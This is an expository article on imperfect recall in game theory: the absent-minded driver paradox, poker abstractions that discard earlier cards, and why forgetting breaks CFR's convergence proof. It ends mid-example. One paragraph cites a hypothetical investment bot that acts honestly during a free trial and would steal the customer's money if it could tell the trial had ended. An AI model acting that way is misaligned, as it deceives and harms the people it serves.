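# Imperfect-recall abstraction: poker programs that deliberately forget

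## Forgetting in game theory and the absent-minded driver

*A Practical Use of Imperfect Recall*, a 2009 paper by Waugh, Zinkevich and colleagues, described poker programs that forget on purpose. As a hand goes on, the programs discard some of what they knew about their earlier cards and use the freed memory to describe the present hand in more detail. Game theorists call this imperfect recall. For decades they mostly kept it out of their models, because results about strategies and equilibria that hold whenever players remember everything can fail when players forget.

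### Games, strategies and memory

The standard model of a game played over time is a tree. Play starts at a node called the root. Each node before the end of the game belongs either to a player or to chance, which stands for events such as the deal of the cards. The branches leaving a node are the available actions, and each end point has a payoff for every player. An information set is a group of nodes that the player to move cannot tell apart, so the player must act the same way at all of them. In poker, two deals that differ only in the opponent's hidden cards lie in the same information set.

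An information set represents forgetting, rather than ordinary ignorance, when it merges nodes that the player's own past would have separated. A player's experience at a node is the ordered list of information sets the player has passed through on the way there, with the action chosen at each. The player has perfect recall if, within each information set, every node has the same experience, so that the player can always reconstruct their own earlier information sets and actions. Otherwise the player has imperfect recall, which means that at some point they no longer know something they once knew or did.

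A player may forget an observation, such as the outcome of a chance event, or one of their own moves. Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*, gave the name absent-mindedness to a stranger case, in which one play of the game can pass through the same information set twice and the player does not know on the second visit that there was a first. These kinds of forgetting do not require a failing memory. They point out that a driver could picture every exit on a highway perfectly and still be unable to work out that this one is the seventeenth. They also mention an older interpretation by the mathematician John Isbell, in which the "player" is an organisation whose agents share one goal but cannot pass on everything they have seen.

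A pure strategy is a complete plan that fixes one action for every information set. A player can randomise in two ways. With a mixed strategy, the player draws one pure strategy at random before play begins and follows it throughout. With a behaviour strategy, the player has a probability for each action at each information set and makes a fresh draw at every decision. Suppose a player must choose left or right twice. A mixed strategy can put half its weight on "left, then left" and half on "right, then right", so that the two choices always match, whereas two separate coin tosses would match only half the time.

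Harold Kuhn proved in 1953 that this difference has no consequences under perfect recall. For every strategy of one kind, there is a strategy of the other kind that leads to each end point with the same probability, whatever the opponents do. The two-choice example shows why this depends on memory. A player who remembers going left can go left again with certainty, and likewise for right, so fresh draws reproduce the matched choices. If the player has forgotten the first choice, they must use the same probabilities after left and right, and fresh draws can no longer reproduce the matched choices.

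Conversely, a player can imitate a behaviour strategy by tossing all the coins in advance, one for each information set. This works unless a single play of the game can reach the same information set twice, because the behaviour strategy then requires two tosses and a complete plan contains only one. As Waugh and colleagues recount, Kuhn's equivalence let theorists apply the whole theory of one-shot games to games played over time, and for forty years they treated games without perfect recall as oddities.

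### The absent-minded driver

Piccione and Rubinstein revived the subject with a one-player problem. A man in a bar late at night is planning his drive home. The second exit of the highway leads home, for a payoff of 4. The first leads into a disastrous area, for a payoff of 0. If he drives past both, he cannot turn back and spends the night at a motel, for a payoff of 1. The exits look alike, and at either one he cannot remember whether he has already passed an exit, so the two form a single information set. He knows this before he sets out.

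He has only two complete plans. Exiting whenever he comes to an exit earns 0, and always driving on earns 1. Neither takes him home, because getting home requires acting differently at two exits where he must act the same way. A mixed strategy picks one of these plans at random, so its expected payoff can't exceed 1.

A behaviour strategy does better. If he continues with probability p at each exit, drawing afresh each time, he gets home with probability p(1 − p) and ends at the motel with probability p². His expected payoff is

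4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p².

Tossing a fair coin at each exit earns 1.25 on average. The slope of the payoff curve, 4 − 6p, reaches zero at p = 2/3, where the average payoff is 4/3. Such a gain is possible only with absent-mindedness, because in a one-player problem without it, some complete plan always does at least as well as any behaviour strategy. Piccione and Rubinstein credit this result to Isbell.

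### Second thoughts at the exit

The best plan the driver can make at the bar is to continue at each exit with probability 2/3. A problem arises when he reaches an exit and reconsiders. If he made this trip many times, he would reach the first exit every night and the second on two nights out of three, so three of every five times he was at an exit, it would be the first. It therefore seems reasonable for him to believe with probability 3/5 that he is at the first exit.

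Let him now pick a new p, to apply here and at any exit still to come. If this is the first exit, the new p earns 4p − 3p² as before. If it is the second, it earns p + 4(1 − p), or 4 − 3p. Weighting the two cases by his belief gives

(3/5)(4p − 3p²) + (2/5)(4 − 3p).

This expected payoff is greatest at p = 1/3, where it is 9/5, compared with 8/5 if he keeps to his plan of p = 2/3. So he wants to exit more often than he planned. Yet his preferences have not changed, and he has learned nothing since leaving the bar, where he already knew he would reach an exit. Piccione and Rubinstein found this paradoxical because two ordinary principles conflict. The first is to keep to a good plan unless information or preferences change, and the second is to maximise expected payoff given one's current beliefs.

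Acting on the new figure would be a mistake by the driver's own standards. Continuing with probability 1/3 at both exits has an expected payoff of 1, the same as never exiting. The revision also doesn't stop at 1/3, because a different plan implies a different belief, which requires another revision. The only plan the driver would not revise is to continue with probability 4/9, which has an expected payoff of 32/27, or about 1.19, when evaluated from the bar.

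The puzzle is starker if the driver cannot toss a coin to decide. His best plan is then to drive on at every exit, for a payoff of 1. Under that plan, he is equally likely to be at either exit, so turning off has an expected payoff of half of 4, or 2.

### The reply: one choice at a time

Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, answered that there is "no paradox or inconsistency". They argued that a driver at one exit controls only his choice there. He can coordinate the two choices only at the bar, before he sets off. So at an exit he should treat his probability of continuing at the other exit as fixed at 2/3, and ask which action is better now.

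Exiting earns 0 at the first exit and 4 at the second, so it is worth (2/5) × 4 = 8/5. Continuing from the second exit earns 1. Continuing from the first brings him to the second, where his planned behaviour earns (1/3) × 4 + (2/3) × 1 = 2. Continuing is therefore worth (3/5) × 2 + (2/5) × 1 = 8/5. Since the two actions are worth the same, he has no reason to change his plan to randomise between them. Piccione and Rubinstein had made the same calculation in their original paper, crediting discussions with Aumann and Roger Myerson, but offered it as only one possible resolution.

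The tie follows from the plan being optimal. Let p₁ and p₂ be the probabilities of continuing at the first and second exits, as if the driver could set them separately. The trip then earns 4p₁ − 3p₁p₂ on average. This changes at the rate 4 − 3p₂ as p₁ increases, and at the rate −3p₁ as p₂ increases. When both probabilities equal p, the two rates add up to 4 − 6p, the slope of the curve he maximised at the bar. The calculation at the exit weighs the same two effects by how often he stands at each exit, so continuing and exiting tie where that slope is zero. Piccione and Rubinstein proved in general that an optimal behaviour strategy always passes the one-choice test when beliefs are formed from frequencies.

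The reply depends on the coin, though. A driver who cannot randomise and plans to "always continue" still finds, when he reconsiders the present exit alone, that exiting is worth 2 and continuing 1. "Always exit" fails as well, because a driver with that plan knows he is at the first exit, and continuing just once would take him home. In *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox*, a response to their critics, Piccione and Rubinstein (1997) insisted that the paradox appears in full in this version, and that the idea of rational choice does not guarantee a randomising device.

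Even with the coin, the same plan is worth 4/3 at the bar and 8/5 at an exit. *The Forgetful Passenger* (Aumann, Hart and Perry, 1997) explains such shifts with a passenger who controls nothing. The car exits with probability 1/2 at each of two intersections that the passenger cannot tell apart. Before the start, the chance of reaching the end of the road is 1/4. At an intersection, the passenger has learned nothing new but should put the chance at 1/3, because this might be the second intersection. A $30 ticket that pays $100 if the car reaches the end therefore has an expected loss of $5 at the start but is a good buy at an intersection. A passenger who buys one at every intersection comes out $5 ahead on average, because the second ticket, when there is one, is more likely to pay than the first.

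### What divides the two readings

Both sides agree on what the driver should plan at the bar. Piccione and Rubinstein call committing to that plan "obviously the normative rule of behavior". The two sides disagree on what a driver at an exit may assume about the other visit.

Aumann and colleagues thought that a driver can't choose p for two exits at once. Piccione and Rubinstein found it no less mysterious to assume that his choice affects only the current exit. The driver knows that he may soon face an identical situation with an identical mind, so they asked why he should assume that changing his mind now has no bearing on what he will do then. They also described a case in which his choice does control later exits. At each exit, the driver consults a computer program and can either accept its output or replace the program, for the rest of the trip, with one that continues with a different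 probability. If he believes that he accepted the output at any earlier exit, replacing the program can look profitable for the same reason that 1/3 looked better than 2/3.

The driver's best choice of p depends on that belief. A driver disposed to replace the program will do so at the first exit and never face the question again. Whenever he does face it, he should be certain that he is at the first exit, and the best p is then 2/3 again. Joseph Halpern based a definition of consistency on a similar idea, that replanning happens only on the first visit. Piccione and Rubinstein were not persuaded, and asked why a driver who can infer where he is from his wish to change the plan should infer nothing from a wish to keep it.

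*The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2023) helps locate the disagreement by separating the rule for forming beliefs from the view of what the present choice implies about other visits. Causal decision theory treats the present choice as leaving all other visits unchanged, and it is paired with the frequency belief of 3/5. Evidential decision theory treats the choice as evidence that the driver acts the same way on every visit, past ones included. It is paired with a belief that counts each trip once, however many exits the trip passes, so the expected payoff at an exit is again 4p − 3p². Under either pairing, the driver has no reason at an exit to change the plan made at the bar.

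The conflict comes from combining the frequency belief with a change that reaches beyond the present exit. Letting the belief vary with p does not remove the conflict. The payoff becomes (8p − 6p²)/(1 + p), which peaks near p = 0.53, because trips that reach both exits count twice. This seems to explain most of the paradox, at least for drivers who can randomise, but a driver still can't tell from it which pairing of belief and change describes him. Piccione and Rubinstein ended the exchange "still confused" about the resolution.

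### The erased direction

This puzzle does not arise for a poker program, because its designers settle the strategy before play and a hand of poker never returns to an earlier information set. However, forgetting can do damage even without absent-mindedness, as Waugh and colleagues show with a small two-player game.

Player 1 chooses left or right and tells player 2. Player 2 may abstain, which ends the game, or play on. If she plays on, the direction is erased from her memory and she has to name it. The game is zero-sum, meaning that whatever one player wins the other loses. Player 2's payoffs are:

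| Player 1's choice | Abstain | Play on, name left | Play on, name right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | −1 | +2 | −10 |
| Right | −1 | −10 | +2 |

Player 2 has three information sets: one after hearing "left", one after hearing "right", and one where she must name the direction. The last contains two nodes that she reaches through different experiences, so she lacks perfect recall, although no play of the game reaches that set twice.

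Suppose first that she uses a behaviour strategy and names left with probability q. After hearing "left", playing on earns 2q − 10(1 − q), or 12q − 10, on average, which beats the −1 from abstaining only if q is above 3/4. After "right" it earns 2 − 12q, which beats abstaining only if q is below 1/4. No q satisfies both conditions, so every behaviour strategy leaves her with −1 or less for at least one direction, and an opponent who knows her strategy will choose that direction. Always abstaining secures −1, so that is the most a behaviour strategy can guarantee.

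Player 2 can guarantee herself 1/2 on average with a mixed strategy. Before play she tosses a fair coin to choose between two complete plans. Under one plan she plays on after "left", abstains after "right", and names left if asked. The other plan is its mirror image. Against either direction she earns +2 half the time and −1 half the time. She never names the wrong direction, because under each plan she plays on only after the direction she will name. She cannot guarantee more, because if player 1 picks each direction with probability 1/2, none of her complete plans earns more than 1/2 on average. Waugh and colleagues describe 1/2 as the first player's reward, but according to the payoffs in their diagram it is player 2's gain, and player 1 gets −1/2.

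In the driver's problem, randomizing afresh at each intersection gives an expected payoff of 4/3, compared with 1 for a mixed strategy, which makes a single random draw in advance. In this game the mixed strategy does better, with an expected payoff of 1/2 compared with −1. Because the advance draw also substitutes for the lost memory, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2024) leave mixed strategies aside in *Imperfect-Recall Games* when they study agents that really do forget.

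Without mixed strategies, the game has no Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither player could gain by changing only their own. Suppose it had one, in which player 1 chooses left with probability x. Player 2 could play on only after "left" and earn 3x − 1, or play on only after "right" and earn 2 − 3x. The larger of these is at least 1/2 for every x, so she must earn at least 1/2 in equilibrium. But player 1 must also be playing his best reply, which holds her to −1 or less whatever behaviour strategy she uses, so no equilibrium can exist. This does not contradict John Nash's theorem that every finite game has an equilibrium, because the theorem concerns mixed strategies.

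Tewolde and colleagues show that a two-player zero-sum game has an equilibrium exactly when the highest payoff a player can guarantee equals the lowest payoff the opponent can hold that player to. Their example is a penalty kick in which the shooter picks a side before the whistle, forgets it, and must pick the same side again when striking the ball. Forgetting one's own move thus does the same harm as forgetting an observation.

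Testing one choice at a time, which justified the driver's plan, helps little here. Suppose player 1 chooses each direction half the time, and player 2 always abstains but plans to name a direction by coin toss if she ever has to. Abstaining earns her −1, and playing on would earn her −4 on average, so she has no reason to switch. Changing what she would name makes no difference, since she never gets that far. Each choice passes the test on its own, although changing two choices together would earn her 1/2.

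If player 2 remembered the direction she had heard, she would name it and earn 2 every time. But remembering can also leave a player worse off. In *The Value of Recall in Extensive-Form Games*, Berker, Tewolde and colleagues (2024) describe an investment bot that a customer tries out in a free trial before handing over her money. A bot that cannot tell whether the trial is over does best to behave honestly throughout, so the customer trusts it. With perfect recall, the bot would behave honestly during the trial and then steal the money. The customer would foresee this and decline to invest, leaving both worse off.

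Waugh and colleagues found the possible lack of an equilibrium discouraging but used imperfect recall anyway. They wanted strong strategies for real poker, which has perfect recall, and the imperfect-recall version of the game was only a means of computing them.

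## Poker abstractions that discard earlier cards

### Shrinking Texas hold'em

Waugh and colleagues worked on the two-player version of Texas hold'em. Each player receives two private cards and bets on them. The dealer then turns up three shared cards (the flop), a fourth (the turn) and a fifth (the river), with a round of betting after each step. A player can fold, match the opponent's bet or raise. If nobody folds, the player with the best five-card hand made from the private and shared cards wins the pot. Limit hold'em fixes the size and number of raises, while no-limit hold'em lets a player bet any amount up to all of their chips.

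They count about 10¹⁸ states in the limit game and about 10¹⁴ information sets for each player, so storing a single strategy would take petabytes of disk space. Their no-limit game, in which each player starts with 1,000 chips, has about 10⁷¹ states. Neither game could be solved directly in 2009. Programmers instead solved an abstraction, a smaller game made by merging information sets or removing actions, and then used its strategy to play the real game.

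Before the flop all suits are equivalent, so the 1,326 possible starting hands can be merged into 169 without losing any strategic information. To shrink the game further, programmers sort hands into buckets, and the program treats all hands in a bucket as identical. They usually sort by hand strength, the chance of beating a random opposing hand once all the cards are out. Waugh and colleagues averaged the square of this number over the cards still to come, which favours hands that might improve. For example, a hand certain to finish at strength 0.5 scores 0.25, while a hand equally likely to finish at 0 or 1 scores 0.5, though both average 0.5 in strength.

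### What remembering costs

Suppose a program sorts hands into eight buckets on each of the four betting rounds and remembers which bucket its hand fell into on every round. By the river, the last round, it must distinguish 8 × 8 × 8 × 8 = 4,096 sequences of buckets. Most of that detail describes earlier rounds, and for any given sequence of three earlier buckets, the program has only eight buckets for its current hand. A program that forgets the earlier rounds can use all 4,096 buckets to grade the strength of its current hand.

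Remembering also means that detail added in an early round increases the number of buckets needed in every later round. If the program distinguished all 169 starting hands and remembered them, the river would need about 21 times as many buckets. If it forgot the starting hand at the flop, the extra detail would add only 161 buckets, all in the first round. Brown, Ganzfried and Sandholm (2015) give an example of a distinction that a program can forget with little harm in *Hierarchical Abstraction, Distributed Equilibrium Computation, and Post-Processing*. A player may want to distinguish king-three from king-four before the flop. Once the flop brings a king, a jack and a nine, the small card will hardly ever matter, but a perfect-recall abstraction must still separate the two hands.

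The programs forget only cards and keep the whole betting history, including their own moves. An abstraction's size on each round is therefore the number of buckets multiplied by the number of betting sequences that lead to a decision there. Johanson, Burch and colleagues (2013), in *Evaluating State-Space Abstractions in Extensive-Form Games*, count 5,670 such sequences on the river in limit hold'em. With 4,096 buckets, the river has about 23 million information sets, nearly all of the abstraction. Because the betting record grows with every move, a hand, unlike the absent-minded driver's trip, never returns to an earlier information set.

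### The 2009 designs

The mildest design by Waugh and colleagues distinguishes all 169 starting hands, then discards that information at the flop. It regroups hands into 64 buckets there and keeps all information from then on. A more radical design discards earlier information on every round, with 64 buckets on the flop, 512 on the turn and 4,096 on the river. Both are almost exactly as large as a perfect-recall abstraction with eight buckets per round.

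Other designs used the freed memory to record whether a hand is strong because of the private cards or because of the shared ones, which both players can use. Hand strength alone does not distinguish the two. A player should bluff less when the shared cards are unlikely to have helped anyone, because an observant opponent will soon notice that strong hands are rare in those situations. If the shared cards make strong hands likely, the player should be more cautious with a good hand.

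To sort the shared cards, Waugh and colleagues first graded private hands into ten strength buckets. For each possible set of shared cards, they counted how many hands moved from each bucket to every other when those cards appeared. A clustering algorithm then grouped sets with similar counts, giving 20 groups on the flop, each split into three on the turn.

The programs often forgot only some of the detail about earlier rounds. One forgot its starting cards but combined the 20 flop groups with eight grades of strength and remembered the result to the end of the hand. A variant used 16 grades on the flop and merged them into eight afterwards. The largest program added the turn groups and kept less detail about earlier strength as the hand went on.

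### The matches

Waugh and colleagues computed every strategy with counterfactual regret minimization (CFR), an algorithm that improves a strategy through repeated self-play. They had no guarantee that CFR would work in forgetful games. They then played the programs against each other until the 95% margin of error was at most 2 millibets per hand in limit play and 64 in no-limit play. A millibet here is a thousandth of the big blind, the larger of the two forced bets that open each hand.

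In limit play, forgetting alone made almost no difference. The three eight-bucket programs finished within 1 millibet of each other, inside the margin of error. However, the program that forgot on every round lost 3 to 5 millibets less to the larger programs than its perfect-recall counterpart did.

The results changed when the forgetful programs also used information about the shared cards. The largest forgetful program beat a perfect-recall program of similar size, with 14 buckets per round, by 7 millibets. A smaller forgetful program with flop groups beat a perfect-recall program of its own size by 5 millibets and drew with the 14-bucket program, which was about twice as large. However, none of the perfect-recall programs had information about the shared cards, so these wins reflect the combined effect of forgetting and the added information. The argument that forgetting helped is indirect: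 a program that also had to remember its starting hand would have had less room for the new information.

In no-limit play, the programs could raise only by the size of the pot, by ten times the pot or by all their chips. Forgetting alone now helped. The table shows the row program's average winnings against the column program, in millibets per hand. The numbers 8 and 12 indicate an abstraction's size by giving the number of buckets per round in a perfect-recall abstraction of about the same size.

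| | Remembers all, 8 | Forgets starting hand, 8 | Forgets every round, 8 | Remembers all, 12 | Forgets starting hand, 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remembers all, 8 | – | −252 | −327 | −435 | −386 |
| Forgets starting hand, 8 | +252 | – | −47 | +68 | −135 |
| Forgets every round, 8 | +327 | +47 | – | +134 | −56 |
| Remembers all, 12 | +435 | −68 | −134 | – | −173 |
| Forgets starting hand, 12 | +386 | +135 | +56 | +173 | – |

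The program that forgot earlier cards on every round beat its equal-sized opponent by 327 millibets and a perfect-recall program about five times larger by 134. Waugh and colleagues suggest that the all-in bet explains the contrast with limit play. A player facing a bet for all their chips needs above all to know how strong their current hand is, and the forgetful programs graded current hand strength most finely. Mistakes before the flop also cost far more when bets have no fixed size.

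The larger forgetful program beat every opponent, but it won less from the weakest program than the perfect-recall program of the same size did (386 versus 435). Waugh and colleagues concluded that forgetting doesn't help in every situation. The gap of 49 is weak evidence for that conclusion because it is smaller than the margin of error on either result.

Two of the programs entered the 2008 AAAI Computer Poker Competition. The largest program with shared-card information won the limit equilibrium event, beating every other entrant by a statistically significant margin. The larger imperfect-recall no-limit program won its event, which repeatedly eliminated the player with the heaviest losses.

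### Strong play and exploitability

These matches did not show how well the programs would do against an opponent who set out to find their weaknesses. Exploitability measures this as the amount a strategy loses, relative to the value of the game, against the best possible reply. A program may beat every rival in a tournament because none happens to attack its weak spots. Johanson and colleagues also point out that match results may not yield a ranking, since A can beat B, B can beat C, and C can beat A. In a milder version, A beats B but B wins more from C than A does, as happened with the 386 and the 435.

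Measuring each finished strategy's exploitability does not show which abstraction is better, either. A strategy solved within an abstraction is prepared for an opponent confined to that abstraction, but real opponents are not confined to it. *Abstraction for Solving Large Incomplete-Information Games* (Sandholm, 2015) explains that a finer abstraction can therefore produce a worse strategy for the real game than a strictly coarser one, although in large poker games strategies from finer abstractions have generally played better.

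Johanson and colleagues got around this with CFR-BR, a variant of CFR that trains the abstract player against an opponent who can use every distinction in the real game. It searches for the least exploitable strategy that an abstraction can express. They compared six pairs of abstractions for limit hold'em. Both abstractions in a pair sorted hands by the same features, but one had perfect recall and the other discarded earlier cards. All twelve had about 57.3 million information sets.

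They also had better ways of sorting hands. A pair of fours and a suited jack-ten have nearly the same expected strength before the flop, 0.570 and 0.575, but the fours usually finish near that average, while the jack-ten tends to end up either strong or weak. One new method compares hands by the whole spread of their possible final strengths. Another, which they used on the river in their best abstraction, grades a hand by its chances against eight groups of opposing hands.

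In direct matches, every forgetful program beat every perfect-recall program, by between 6.5 and 39.9 thousandths of a big blind per hand (±1.1). The exploitability of the same strategies showed no consistent pattern. With the best sorting features, the forgetful program beat its perfect-recall counterpart by 24.8, yet their exploitabilities were nearly equal, at 282.4 and 282.9. With CFR-BR, the forgetful program was less exploitable in five of the six pairs. In the sixth, which used the older strength measures throughout, exploitability was 89.6 with perfect recall and 94.8 with forgetting.

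A further test with the best features separated forgetting itself from what it makes possible:

| Abstraction | Buckets on the four rounds | Exploitability with CFR-BR |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect recall | 10; 100; 1,000; 10,000 | 84.0 |
| Forgetful, same numbers | 10; 100; 1,000; 10,000 | 89.8 |
| Forgetful, redistributed | 169; 9,000; 9,000; 9,000 | 64.8 |

A program that forgot earlier cards did slightly worse than a perfect-recall program with the same number of buckets on each round. The gain came from moving buckets to earlier rounds. Removing one bucket on the river makes room for nine on the turn or 81 on the flop, because so many betting sequences lead to the river. By giving up a tenth of the river buckets, Johanson and colleagues could raise the flop from 100 buckets to 9,000 and the turn from 1,000 to 9,000, and give each of the 169 starting hands its own bucket. A perfect-recall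 program that separated all the starting hands had room for only four buckets on each later round.

This may explain why forgetting alone achieved so little in limit play in 2009, since those programs kept the same numbers of buckets after the first round. However, CFR-BR has a proof only for perfect recall, so a forgetful abstraction might contain a better strategy than the one CFR-BR found. The 64.8 is therefore a safe upper limit, while the 89.8 may understate what forgetting can do without redistribution.

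### What the later champions used

By 2015 Sandholm was describing forgetting as one of the two main ideas in the leading practical method for grouping hands. The other was to compare hands by the buckets they are likely to reach on the next round. Tartanian7, the program by Brown and colleagues that won the no-limit event at the 2014 Annual Computer Poker Competition, sorted flops into 60 groups. It remembered the group for the rest of the hand but could forget other details about the cards within each group. Remembering the group allowed separate parts of a supercomputer to work on separate groups.

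Libratus beat four top professionals at two-player no-limit hold'em over 120,000 hands. Brown and Sandholm's *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker* explains that the program first used an imperfect-recall abstraction to compute a strategy for the whole game, called the blueprint. The blueprint treated every hand separately on the first two rounds, then sorted 55 million turn hands into 2.5 million buckets and 2.4 billion river hands into 1.25 million. During play, Libratus replaced the blueprint's strategy for those last two rounds by solving the rest of the game afresh, using the blueprint's estimates of what each hand was worth and treating every hand individually.

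DeepStack, whose creators included three of the 2009 authors, also defeated professionals at no-limit hold'em. Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues (2017) explain in *DeepStack* that the program computed no complete strategy in advance and never merged its own hands when choosing an action. It sorted hands into 1,000 buckets only as input to neural networks that estimated the value of positions beyond its lookahead.

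Moravčík and colleagues also report that four abstraction-based competition programs could be beaten by more than three big blinds per hand, four times what a player loses by folding every hand. Forgetting earlier cards may not be the main cause, because those programs also had to round an opponent's bet to a size in their abstraction. Sandholm had already warned that clever bet sizing could severely exploit this rounding.

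Pluribus, which beat professionals at six-player no-limit hold'em, still discarded earlier buckets in its blueprint. Brown and Sandholm (2019), in *Supplementary Materials for Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker*, state that it treated two situations as the same if the betting and the current bucket matched, whatever the earlier buckets had been. The blueprint had only 200 buckets on each round after the first, so a bucket on the flop covered 6,434 different situations on average. From the flop onwards, Pluribus also searched for a better strategy during play. This search distinguished every hand on the current round and used 500 buckets on each later round.

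These programs therefore used coarse buckets mostly to estimate later play, and based the current decision on exact cards. Coarse buckets are now largely unnecessary in limit hold'em, the game of the first 2009 matches, because researchers have since solved the two-player version almost perfectly.

### Keeping some of the past

Fu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Outcome-Based Imperfect-Recall*, argue that the standard methods discard too much information. These methods compare hands only by how they may turn out from the present round on. On the river no cards remain to be dealt, so the methods compare hands only by how often they win, tie and lose against the 990 hands the opponent might hold. Only 20,687 combinations of these numbers occur, while a program that loses no information would distinguish 2,428,287,420 river hands, so very different hands end up in the same class. If the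 program also keeps the class each hand belonged to on earlier rounds, the number of classes rises to 638,585,633.

Fu and colleagues prove the ceiling of 20,687 river buckets only for forgetful abstractions that rate hands by their results against a random opposing hand. Other abstractions can separate hands with the same overall record, either by rating each hand against eight separate groups of opposing hands, as Johanson and colleagues did, or by grouping the shared cards. Libratus's blueprint had about 60 times as many river buckets as the ceiling would allow.

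More classes alone would be expected to help, so a fairer test is whether including history helps when the number of classes stays the same. Fu, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested this in *KrwEmd* with a method that describes a hand by its chances of winning, tying and losing on the present round and on each earlier one. The method measures how much two hands differ on each round, adds up the differences with a weight for each round, and groups similar hands. The result is still an imperfect-recall abstraction, but some information from earlier rounds helps determine each hand's bucket.

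When given as many classes as the finest history-free abstraction, KrwEmd produced less exploitable strategies under all four weightings tested. The best weighting gave the current round 7, the previous round 5 and the first round 3, and the worst reversed that order. In a second test, with about a tenth as many classes on the later rounds, KrwEmd also beat two standard history-free methods under every weighting, and the steepest weights, 16, 4 and 1, did best. These results support Waugh and colleagues' assumption that recent cards matter most, but they also suggest that it is worth using a little memory on older cards.

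Fu and colleagues ran these tests on a small game they designed, with 40 cards, three betting rounds and three-card hands, because measuring exploitability in full hold'em would have taken too much computation. They expect the advantage to carry over to full hold'em, but they have not yet tested the method there, and that game has a fourth round and far more history to compress.

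## What forgetting does to counterfactual regret minimization

CFR ran unchanged on imperfect-recall poker games, and the strategies it produced won competitions. But the proof that CFR approaches an equilibrium has two steps that assume perfect recall, and either can fail without it. One adds up regrets from different information sets, and the other averages the strategies from successive rounds of self-play.

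### One iteration of CFR

Regret is how much more a player would have earned over past rounds with the best fixed strategy than with the strategies actually played. *Regret Minimization in Games with Incomplete Information* (Zinkevich, Johanson and colleagues, 2007) showed how to reduce regret in a large game, where there are far too many complete strategies to compare. Its algorithm keeps a separate running total of regret for every action at every information set.

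Each iteration begins by working out what an information set is worth to the player under the current strategies. In Lanctot, Gibson and colleagues (2012), in *No-Regret Learning in Extensive-Form Games with Imperfect Recall*, this counterfactual value is

v(I) = Σ π₋ᵢ(h) × π(h, z) × u(z).

The sum runs over every position h in the information set I and every end point z that can follow it. The player's payoff at z is u(z), and π(h, z) is the probability of getting from h to z. The factor π₋ᵢ(h) is the probability that chance and the opponents make the moves that lead to h. It leaves out the probabilities of the player's own moves, as if the player had been trying to reach h. Even information sets that the player currently avoids therefore get a value, so CFR can detect when one is worth visiting.

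The local regret of an action is the counterfactual value if the player always chose that action at I, minus the value under the current strategy. The rest of the strategy stays the same. CFR adds this regret to the action's total and then applies regret matching:

probability of a in the next iteration = R⁺(a) / Σ R⁺(b).

Here R⁺(a) is action a's total, or zero if that total is negative, and the sum is over all actions b at the information set. If no total is positive, the player chooses each action with equal probability.

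Suppose a player can call or fold, folding is always worth 0, and the player starts by choosing each half the time. If calling is worth 4 in the first iteration, the strategy is worth 2, so calling has a regret of +2 and folding has a regret of −2. Only calling has a positive total regret, so the player always calls in the second iteration. Suppose the opponent has adapted and calling is now worth −5. The strategy is then worth −5, so calling adds 0 to its total regret and folding adds 5. The totals are now 2 for calling and 3 for folding, so the player calls with probability 2/5 in the third iteration.

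Whatever the opponent does, this rule drives the average local regret at each information set towards zero. After T iterations, this average is at most Δ√n/√T, where n is the number of actions and Δ is the gap between the player's highest and lowest payoffs in the game. This bound holds even without perfect recall.

The strategies may keep changing, so CFR's final output is their average. In a two-player zero-sum game, if neither player's average regret exceeds ε, neither can gain more than 2ε by abandoning their average strategy while the other player keeps theirs. For their poker programs, Waugh and colleagues ran between 500 million and 10 billion iterations, sampling the cards at random in each one. This took between a day and a week on eight nodes of a computing cluster.

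### The average of two good plans

CFR averages strategies separately at each information set, weighting each strategy's action probabilities by the probability that the strategy reaches that set. With perfect recall, the averaged strategy earns exactly the average of what the original strategies earn, against any opponent. The proof of convergence relies on this equality.

The equality fails in the erased-direction game, where player 2 gets −1 for abstaining, +2 for naming the correct direction and −10 for naming the wrong one. Her two good plans are to play on only after "left" and then name left, or to play on only after "right" and then name right. Each earns 1/2 on average against an opponent who chooses each direction half the time.

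The average of the two plans plays on half the time after either direction. When it has to name a direction, it names left half the time. Naming a direction by coin toss earns −4 on average, so the averaged strategy earns

(1/2) × (−1) + (1/2) × (−4) = −2.5.

This is worse than always abstaining. Averaging the plans separately at each information set removes the connection between when player 2 plays on and which direction she names.

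Drawing one of the plans at random before play would preserve it. A poker program could do the equivalent by storing the strategies from many iterations and drawing one for each hand, but that would use up the memory that forgetting was meant to save.

### Gains that cancel

Even without the averaging problem, low local regrets need not mean low total regret. The proof for perfect recall rests on the inequality

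total regret ≤ Σ max R⁺(I, a).

The right-hand side adds up the largest positive regret total from each of the player's information sets. If all these local regrets become small relative to the number of iterations, so does their sum.

The gain from replacing the strategy played in one iteration with some other fixed strategy is a sum over the positions where the player acts. The term for each position is the gain from making the new strategy's choice there and then returning to the old strategy, multiplied by the probability that the new strategy reaches that position.

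With perfect recall, the player has made the same earlier choices at every position in an information set, so the player's own contribution to the probability of reaching each position is the same number. Dividing it out leaves exactly the local regret that CFR measures. Since this number is at most 1, the player's total regret cannot exceed the sum of the positive local regrets.

After forgetting, one information set can contain positions that the player reached through different earlier choices. A new strategy can change those choices to reach the positions where an action does well more often and those where it does badly less often. Local regret is summed over all these positions, so the gains and losses may cancel even though a better strategy is available.

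### A deadlock after three iterations

Lanctot and colleagues constructed a zero-sum game in which this happens. Chance picks one of four deals, here called A, B, C and D, with equal probability. Player 1 learns only whether the deal is one of A and B or one of C and D, and can pass for a payoff of 0 or continue. If player 1 continues, player 2, who sees the exact deal, can pass or continue. If player 2 passes, player 1 loses ξ, an amount between 0 and 1, after A or D, and wins ξ after B or C.

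If both continue, player 1 forgets which pair it was and must choose left or right, for a payoff of +1 or −1. Each direction wins in two of the four deals. In particular, left wins after B and right wins after C.

CFR starts with every choice at even odds and proceeds as follows:

| Iteration | Player 1's strategy | Player 2's strategy | What the regrets favour next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Even odds everywhere | Even odds everywhere | Player 2 should pass after A and D, and continue after B and C |
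| 2 | Even odds everywhere | Passes after A and D, continues after B and C | Player 1 should pass with either pair |
| 3 onwards | Always passes; would choose left or right at even odds | Unchanged | No further change |

In the second iteration, continuing is bad for player 1 with either pair, because player 1 loses ξ in one of the two deals and the other leads to a coin toss worth 0 on average. Player 1 therefore starts to pass. The choice between left and right does not improve either, because only B and C now lead to it, they are equally likely, and left is better in one while right is better in the other.

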